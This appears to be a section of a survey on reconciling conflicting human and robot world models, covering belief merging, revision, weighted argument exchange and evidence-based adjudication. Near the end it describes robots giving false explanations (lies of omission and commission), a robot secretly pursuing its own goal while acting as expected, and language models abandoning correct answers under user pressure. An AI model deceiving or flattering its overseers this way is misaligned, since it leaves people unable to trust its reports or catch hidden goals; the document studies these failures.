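Adding up distances favours the majority. An alternative called Gmax first compares situations by their distance from the party each suits least, and uses the other distances only to break ties. Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate the difference with four co-owners of a block of flats considering a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more would raise the rent considerably. Two owners want all three, one wants nothing built, and one wants the court and the car park without a higher rent. Adding up distances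 leads to building all three and raising the rent, while Gmax leads to building either the court or the car park.

This kind of compromise makes sense for goals but can be absurd for beliefs. Suppose the agent thinks the cup is in the left drawer and not the right, the human thinks the opposite, and μ rules out only the cup being in both. "Left only" is at distance 0 from the agent's beliefs and 2 from the human's, and "right only" is the reverse. "Neither drawer" is at distance 1 from both. Gmax therefore selects "neither drawer", although both parties are sure the cup is in one of them.

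Konieczny and Pino Pérez similarly argue that when doctors recommend different treatments, it is better to choose one than to blend them. For this reason, some operators keep only situations that at least one party considers possible. In the cup example, such an operator would leave both drawers as possibilities.

With equal weights, a party can also win by spelling out more of what she believes. Suppose μ is now the constraint that the cup is in exactly one of the two drawers. If the agent says only "it's in the left drawer" and the human says only "it isn't in the left drawer", the two possibilities tie. If the human adds "it's in the right drawer", the total for the left drawer rises to 2 while the total for the right stays at 1, so she wins. Her addition already follows from μ and her first statement, so it provides no new evidence. The postulate about equivalent knowledge bases doesn't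 prevent this, because her two knowledge bases are equivalent only if μ holds.

A party could deliberately submit something other than her actual knowledge base to get a merged result she prefers. Konieczny and Pino Pérez report that few merging operators fully resist this kind of manipulation.

### Revision that can refuse new information

An agent can also keep its own knowledge base and decide whether to accept what the human tells it. AGM revision doesn't allow this because it always accepts new information. In credibility-limited revision, which Hansson and others developed, the agent has a set of claims it considers credible. It revises its beliefs as in AGM revision if the new claim is in this set, and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

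When the human says that the cup isn't in the left drawer, the agent either adopts ¬*p* and keeps *q*, or keeps both of its original beliefs. Unlike merging with equal weights, this never leaves *p* undecided. Someone has to choose the set of credible claims, which now determines whose belief prevails, as the weights did in merging.

Under the operator of Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari, whether the hearer accepts a claim depends on the reasons given for it. As Vasileiou and Yeoh describe it, she adds the whole explanation to her knowledge base and finds every minimal unsatisfiable set. She then removes at least one formula from each set, possibly including formulas from the explanation. She believes the claim only if enough of the formulas supporting it remain.

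Vasileiou and Yeoh apply this operator to their example in which Bob tells Alice that Charlie, though worried, sleeps well because he has a coping strategy. Four formulas together cause the contradiction, and removing any one of them resolves it.

| What Alice gives up | What she concludes about Charlie |
|---|---|
| Her rule that his worry causes insomnia | He doesn't have insomnia |
| That he has a coping strategy | He has insomnia |
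| Bob's rule about coping strategies | He has insomnia |
| That he is worried | Nothing either way |

Alice accepts Bob's claim in only one of the four cases. In the second and third, she rejects part of his explanation and keeps her original conclusion. The operator treats her formulas and Bob's alike, so it needs a separate rule for choosing among the four.

Asking for reasons helps an agent because it can then examine them separately. A human might say that the cup isn't in the left drawer because she moved it this morning. The agent could doubt that she moved it, or accept that she did but suspect that somebody has since put it back. It couldn't distinguish these possibilities if she had said only that the cup wasn't there.

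The order of the messages can matter in both kinds of revision. If the agent finds both *p* and ¬p credible and hears one after the other, it believes whichever it heard last. Konieczny and Pino Pérez report an argument by Delgrande, Dubois and Lang that favouring the later message is unjustified if the world hasn't changed, because it isn't necessarily more reliable. Delgrande and colleagues propose giving each message a weight and merging all the messages, which again requires someone to supply the weights.

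### Exchanging weighted arguments

*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) presents a method that lets the two parties influence each other without sharing everything they believe. Either party can change its mind, unlike in DR-Arg, where the explainer's conclusion always stands.

Each party has a private graph of arguments for and against a claim. It gives every argument a starting score between 0 and 1, which reflects how convincing the argument is by itself. Other arguments then raise or lower that score. In the version that Rago and colleagues use for their examples, an argument with starting score *s* has the strength

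s + (1 − s)(F − G) if F > G,

s − s(G − F) otherwise,

where F is the combined strength of the arguments for it and G that of the arguments against it. Two arguments on the same side with strengths *x* and *y* have a combined strength of x + y − xy. A party accepts the disputed claim if its strength is above 0.5, rejects it if it is below, and is neutral at exactly 0.5.

Rago and colleagues give an example with letters, which we can turn into a dispute about the cup:

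| Argument | Role | Agent's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*: The cup is in the right drawer | Disputed claim | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| *a*: The map lists it in the left drawer | Against *e* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *b*: Someone moved it yesterday | For *e* | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| *c*: An engineer checked the map last week | For *a* | 0.6 | Not aware of it |
| *d*: The map often mixes up the drawers | Against *a* | Not aware of it | 0.6 |
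| *f*: The left drawer was empty for cleaning yesterday | For *b* | Not aware of it | 0.5 |

For the agent, *c* raises the strength of *a* to 0.92, and the claim falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × (0.92 − 0.4) = 0.34. For the human, *d* lowers *a* to 0.32 and *f* raises *b* to 0.6, so the claim rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.32) = 0.71. The agent therefore rejects the claim and the human accepts it.

The human and the agent begin by stating *a* and *b*, which both already know. The agent then reveals *c*. The human finds it unconvincing and scores it at 0.2, so the strength she assigns to the claim drops only to 0.65. If she had scored *c* at 1, the strength would have dropped to 0.43 and she would have accepted the agent's view.

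The human can reply with *d* or *f*. She considers *d* the stronger argument, but if the agent scores both as she does, *d* raises the claim's strength for the agent only to 0.42. *f* raises it to 0.55, so the agent accepts the claim and the exchange ends. A good choice of argument therefore depends on its effect on the claim as well as its own strength. To estimate this effect, the human adds each argument in turn to those already disclosed, using her own scores because she can't see the agent's.

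### What the simulations found

Rago and colleagues tested the method only with simulated parties. They generated graphs of 30 arguments and gave each party 15 of them, with random scores. They ran 1,000 exchanges for each combination of settings, all starting from a disagreement. In the exchanges below, the simulated human chose the arguments she expected to have the most effect, and a confirmation bias lowered her scores for the agent's arguments by 0.2.

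| How the agent chooses its arguments | Score it gives the human's new arguments | Disagreements resolved | Resolved in favour of the agent's original view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest first | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| Strongest first | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| Strongest first | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |
| Most effective first | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% |

A more receptive agent resolved more disagreements but was much less likely to prevail. As in merging, a number chosen in advance largely determined whose view won. Even when the agent gave every new argument the highest possible score, almost half the exchanges ended without agreement.

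Two-way exchanges resolved more disagreements than one-way explanations. When the agent could only list up to four arguments bearing directly on the claim, and the human with the same bias never replied, they resolved 8.6% of disagreements. When the agent was still limited to four arguments but could respond to the human's, they resolved 11.9%.

These percentages depend on random graphs and scores, so they don't predict how often real people would reach agreement. They also measure only whether the parties agreed, not whether they were right, since the simulated claims had no true answer.

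The agent may also agree with the human about a claim without knowing what to change in its model. Vasileiou and colleagues object that argument graphs of this kind ignore the internal structure of arguments. In the Fetch example, a human's arguments might convince the agent that it can move, but the agent couldn't determine from the graph whether to delete the rule about the arm or record the arm as tucked.

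### Symmetry, wording, order and disclosure

| | Distance-based merging | Revision that can refuse | Argument exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it treat the parties alike? | Yes, if the weights are equal | No, only the hearer's beliefs change | Yes, but each scores the other's arguments |
| Does wording matter? | Not between logically equivalent knowledge bases | Yes, if the hearer's beliefs are a list of formulas | Yes, if a party splits an argument in two |
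| Does the order of speaking matter? | No | Yes | Only by affecting which arguments come out |
| What must the parties disclose? | Everything they believe | The claim, and in some versions the reasons for it | Some arguments, and whether they accept the claim |

Wording affects the result of revision because a hearer who gives up a formula loses everything in it, as in the earlier example of the arm and the torso. In an argument exchange, a party can gain from presenting the same point twice. An argument with a strength of 0.6 counts as 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84 if the party presents two versions of it.

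Rago and colleagues prove that the same set of disclosed arguments always leads to the same views, regardless of who contributed each argument or in what order. The proof assumes that each party gives a new argument the same score no matter who presents it. But an exchange stops as soon as the parties agree, so an early argument can end it before a later one is disclosed. In the cup example, the agent accepts the claim after hearing *f* and never learns that its map often mixes up the drawers.

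Merging requires the most from the human, since she has to state everything she believes before the operator can compare it with KB_A. In an exchange, she only has to produce arguments as she needs them, but both parties must agree on which arguments count for or against which others. A human who thinks last week's check has no bearing on where the cup is now can give that argument a low score, but she has no way to dispute its relevance. Because scores are private, the agent wouldn't learn that she had scored it low.

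## Using evidence to decide whose model is wrong

A merging operator can combine two conflicting models, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each one. Deciding which model is wrong, called adjudication, requires evidence from outside both. The agent should first find out what the disagreement is about, because people can object to a plan even when neither party is mistaken about the world.

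### What the disagreement is about

Suppose a hospital robot plans to take a detour to deliver medicine, and a nurse objects that it should use the corridor. Her objection could have several causes.

| Subject of the disagreement | Example | How to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The current state | The robot's map shows the corridor blocked, but the nurse thinks it is open | Check the corridor |
| What actions do | She thinks the robot can drive over the cable on the floor | Find out what the robot can drive over |
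| The goal | The robot is avoiding a ward where patients are asleep, but she cares only about speed | Ask her what she wants |
| The consequences | She knows that the robot can't cross the cable, but hasn't noticed that her route crosses it | Go through the route with her |

Only disagreements about the state or actions involve an error about the world. The nurse is the authority on what she wants. If she has merely overlooked a consequence, the two models may be identical, and changing either would introduce a mistake.

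The agent can tell these cases apart by asking for her plan and the result she expects. If the plan fails on her account of the facts, she has made a reasoning error. If it works on her account but fails in the agent's model, a step-by-step comparison will show which fact they disagree about. If it works in both models and beats the agent's plan, the agent's planner has missed a better plan. She and the agent may also be using the same word for different things, such as two different corridors.

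### A wrong goal caused by a false belief

A person can also ask for the wrong thing because she is mistaken about the agent. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a user who asks a household robot for tea. She wants it made with good leaves, and suggests a plan in which the robot climbs a ladder to fetch them. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can reach some poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. If it only corrects her belief about the ladder, it will make tea with the poor leaves, which satisfies her literal request but isn't what she wants.

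Let G_H be the goal the human states and G\* the goal she really has. The stated goal is misaligned if some plan achieves G_H in the agent's model without achieving G\*. If she asks for tea, asking her whether tea is all she wants won't help, because people don't state conditions they can't imagine being false, such as that tea contains water.

Her unworkable plan is more informative. The robot runs it in her model, where it does work, and obtains the state S that she expects at the end. Her real goal must then lie between what she said and what she expects:

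G_H ⊆ G\* ⊆ S.

If the robot can achieve everything in S by other means, it needs no further information. Otherwise it asks about individual facts, such as whether she minds if it doesn't use the ladder. If she says she doesn't mind, it can look for a plan that achieves the rest of S.

To choose its questions, the robot estimates how likely each fact *f* is to be part of her goal:

p(f ∈ G\*) ∝ exp(−β · |C(π_H) − C(π_f)|),

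where π_H is her plan, π_f is the cheapest plan in her model that achieves both G_H and *f*, and β reflects how reliably people choose cheap plans. Wanting just any tea doesn't explain why she would bother with a ladder, but wanting good leaves does. So does wanting the robot to use a ladder for its own sake, which is why it has to ask. The order of the questions also depends on how much each answer would reveal about whether the robot can achieve her goal.

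In an earlier version of the paper, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) tested the method on 25 planning problems, each with one fact missing from the stated goal. In 13 of them, the robot found a suitable plan without asking anything. In block stacking, it still asked about 90% of the possible facts. The method assumes the robot already knows the human's model, so it can't reveal that she believes in the ladder plan for some other reason.

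A related paper, *Expectation Alignment* (2024), shows that a false belief can make it impossible to state a goal correctly. A supervisor wants a robot to press whichever of two switches leads to a safe state, and she specifies the task with a reward function, which gives each outcome a score that the robot tries to maximise. She has mixed up the switches, so any reward function she thinks is correct will make the robot press the dangerous one. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the robot should aim for the outcome she expects instead of looking for one "true" reward. Telling her which switch is which would also solve the problem.

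### Tests on which the two models disagree

When the human and the agent disagree about the world, the most direct evidence is an observation for which their models predict different results. The planner search that distinguishes two possible repairs of an agent's model can also find a plan that tests these predictions. The agent can then carry out the plan, or observe the world directly, instead of asking the human what would happen.

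The test has to be safe even if the human is wrong. Fetch could settle whether it can drive with its arm out by crossing the room that way, but it might topple over. Moving a few centimetres is safer, but success would show only that short moves are possible. The robot could instead stretch out its arm while standing still and measure how far its weight shifts, which tests the reason for the rule against driving with the arm out. Running the drive in a simulator built from the agent's own model would only repeat what that model predicts.

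A failed test can have more than one explanation. If a robot doesn't get through a corridor, the corridor may be blocked or one of the robot's wheels may have jammed. Looking into the corridor avoids this ambiguity, but shows only its present state. A nurse who saw the corridor open at nine may have been right even if the robot finds it blocked at noon. The robot should then update its map without concluding that she is unreliable.

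### Who reported it, when and how

Provenance, the record of where a fact came from, helps most when the agent can't run a test. If the map entry dates from last year and the nurse walked down the corridor this morning, the agent has a reason to prefer her report that doesn't depend on her being human. If the entry comes from a scan the robot made a minute ago, the agent should probably prefer the map. Provenance is better evidence than a language model's ranking of how plausible each correction sounds, because it concerns this particular corridor rather than corridors in general.

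The August 2026 study *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* tested a method that keeps such records when one worker hands an unfinished task to another. Thirteen students played a ten-minute game in which they fetched medicine and carried messages for five patients. They then had five minutes to write a report for whoever would take over. The game logged their movements, pick-ups and deliveries, but not what the characters told them, so the reports and the log each contained information that the other lacked.

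The method converts both sources into facts of the same form and labels each fact as disputed or as supported by the log, the player or both. It keeps both versions of a disputed fact and removes facts that later events have made obsolete, so "Lily needs medicine" disappears once the log shows that Lily received it. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then writes a new report from the result.

The researchers compared this with giving the same model the log and the player's report directly. They estimated how much searching each report would save a successor and how much effort its false statements would waste. The combined score below is the searching still left to do plus three times the effort wasted on false statements, so lower is better. All figures are medians for the 13 games.

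| Report | Cost of false statements | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the player | 136 | 1,151 |
| Generated from the log alone | 0 | 275 |
| Generated from both sources, with reconciliation | 46 | 370 |
| Generated from both sources directly | 180 | 773 |

Given the same information, reconciled reports had a median penalty for false statements about a quarter of that for direct reports, and saved a similar amount of searching. The direct reports repeated the players' mistakes and added claims found in neither source. Reconciled reports also saved significantly more searching than reports based on the log alone. But the log-only reports did best on the combined measure, because players often misremembered names and places, and the method couldn't check anything that only the players had seen. The researchers chose the combined measure's weight of three themselves, and based their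 conclusions on the separate measures.

Reconciliation's advantage over the direct approach disappeared with a stronger language model. With GPT-5.6-terra, the direct reports had a median combined cost of 203, compared with 233 for the reconciled ones, and false statements added nothing to either median. The paper's discussion section still describes this comparison as untested. An explicit record of sources is still useful for checking claims, but the generated reports didn't show it.

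The study guaranteed that the log was correct, so any player who contradicted it was wrong. This avoided the hardest part of adjudication. A real map can be out of date, and a method that assumes the map is correct would then replace an accurate report with a wrong one. Nobody tried to continue the game from the reports, so the effects of errors in them are estimates.

### How often each party has been right

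The agent can also consider how often each party has been right about the kind of fact in dispute. A nurse may be excellent at judging which corridors are open but poor at judging what the robot can lift, so a single reliability score for her would be misleading in both cases.

Suppose that the nurse has been right about corridors 90% of the time and the map 70% of the time. She says that this corridor is open, and the map shows it blocked. Before considering either source, the agent thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If the sources make their errors independently, and are as accurate about open corridors as about blocked ones, the odds that the corridor is open are

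(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.07.

The chance of getting these two reports is 0.27 if the corridor is open, meaning the nurse is right and the map is wrong, and 0.07 if it is blocked. The probability that the corridor is open is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%.

That isn't yet enough for the robot to decide what to do. Suppose it loses 20 minutes if it enters a blocked corridor, 8 minutes if it takes the detour needlessly, and 2 minutes if it checks the corridor first.

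| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Take the corridor | 0.206 × 20 = 4.1 minutes |
| Take the detour | 0.794 × 8 = 6.4 minutes |
| Look first | 2 minutes |

Looking is the robot's best option, even though the nurse is probably right. It would still be best if looking gave the wrong answer one time in twenty, though the expected loss would rise to about 2.5 minutes. If looking is reliable, the robot should look whenever the probability that the corridor is open is between 25% and 90%. Looking would waste time here only if the nurse were right more than about 95% of the time.

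Provenance can change the inputs to the calculation. If the map entry comes from a scan made this morning, and such scans are right 95% of the time, the probability that the corridor is open falls to 32%. The robot should still look, but if it can't, it should now take the detour.

The percentages also depend on how many cases the agent has checked. Nine correct reports out of ten don't establish that the nurse is right 90% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession, a common cautious estimate, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 10 out of 12, or 83%. The probability that the corridor is open then falls from 79% to 68%, and the detour becomes the better choice for a robot that can't look.

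### Sources that share their errors

The calculation treats the nurse and the map as independent, which they may not be. If a second, equally reliable nurse also says that the corridor is open, the probability rises to 97% and the robot no longer needs to look. But if she is only repeating what the first nurse told her, her report adds no evidence and the probability stays at 79%. An agent that doesn't record where each nurse got her information will skip a check it should have made.

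How often the nurse is right when she and the map disagree also depends on whether their errors overlap. If the nurse is right 90% of the time, the map is right 70% of the time, and they are never wrong about the same corridor, she is right in 75% of their disagreements. If she makes mistakes only when she relies on the same faulty map, she is right every time she contradicts it. Partial overlap gives a figure between 75% and 100%.

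An agent can also mislead itself if it estimates the nurse's accuracy by comparing her reports with its own map. With the figures above and independent errors, she will agree with the map 66% of the time, so she will appear 66% accurate instead of 90%, while the map will appear perfect. The agent will then side with the map in every later dispute. Checking again with the same sensor doesn't always help, because a sensor that mistakes a shiny floor for an obstacle will probably make the same mistake twice. The agent needs a different sensor, or a person who hasn't seen the map, to check the result.

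### Explanations that aren't true

What the agent tells the human can also make the evidence unreliable. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* considers what happens when an agent's explanations need not match its own model. In their example, a supervisor asks a robot in a damaged building for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks the way in two places, and the true explanation has to mention both.

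A false explanation can be shorter than a true one. The robot could say that there is no door between the engine room and the pool, or that rubble blocks that door. Either claim rules out every route the supervisor had in mind and changes her model once instead of twice. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the first a lie of omission, because the robot denies something that its model contains, and the second a lie of commission, because the robot makes something up. Without the original requirement of honesty, a search for the smallest explanation would rank both lies above the truth.

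They stress that an agent won't lie in these ways unless someone programs it to. Removing the requirement also makes the search larger, since there are many more false models than corrections towards the true one. But they make an exception for the omissions in ordinary minimal explanations. In the example, the supervisor later learns that a wall by the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. The robot knew that the area behind the wall was also blocked but hadn't mentioned it.

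When a person or agent decides whose model is wrong, they may mistake an earlier explanation for independent evidence. If the supervisor believes that there is no door because the robot told her so, her belief doesn't confirm the robot's account. A record of where each belief came from would reveal this circularity. A visit to the engine room would test the claim directly, but the supervisor is outside the building and has asked the robot to report what it sees.

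An agent can deceive without giving an explanation. It can follow the route the human expects while pursuing a different goal, and she will have no reason to object. In the example, the robot climbs over the rubble as she expected, but it does so because its goal is to spend the afternoon by the pool. Watching for disagreements can't reveal a difference in goals when the agent acts as she expects.

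### Language models that accept false corrections

Several of the systems for correcting an agent use a language model to interpret what the person says. If the same model also judges whether she is right, it may accept her claim without good reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in four small open-weight models. After a model answered a question correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer without evidence and asked whether the model was sure. The study also measured how often a model corrected a wrong answer when given a note containing relevant evidence, presented either as a reference or as the user's own claim. The figures are averages over four sets of questions.

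| Model | Correct answers abandoned without evidence | Wrong answers corrected by a reference note | Wrong answers corrected by the same note as a user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The last column is the most relevant to a robot, because a person who corrects it usually presents the evidence as her own claim. All four models were less likely to accept good evidence in that form, even though most of them readily accepted corrections that came with no evidence.

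Training a model to stand firm can make it less likely to correct its mistakes. After such training, the share of correct answers that Llama 3.1 abandoned on a fact-checking task fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell by about 50 points. Training the model both to keep correct answers and to correct wrong ones reduced this trade-off but did not eliminate it.

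These are small models, and larger ones vary. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) challenged commercial models' answers to arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters. When a user disagreed fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing new work, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points.

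The comparison suggests that the important difference is whether the language model checks the claim before it answers. It can check arithmetic by recalculating, but it can't find out whether a corridor is open by rereading a conversation. The agent can use the language model to turn the nurse's remark into a claim, store it with her name and the time, and leave the map unchanged until it has inspected the corridor or weighed her report against the map. If she insists, the agent then gives her claim no extra weight unless she explains how she knows.
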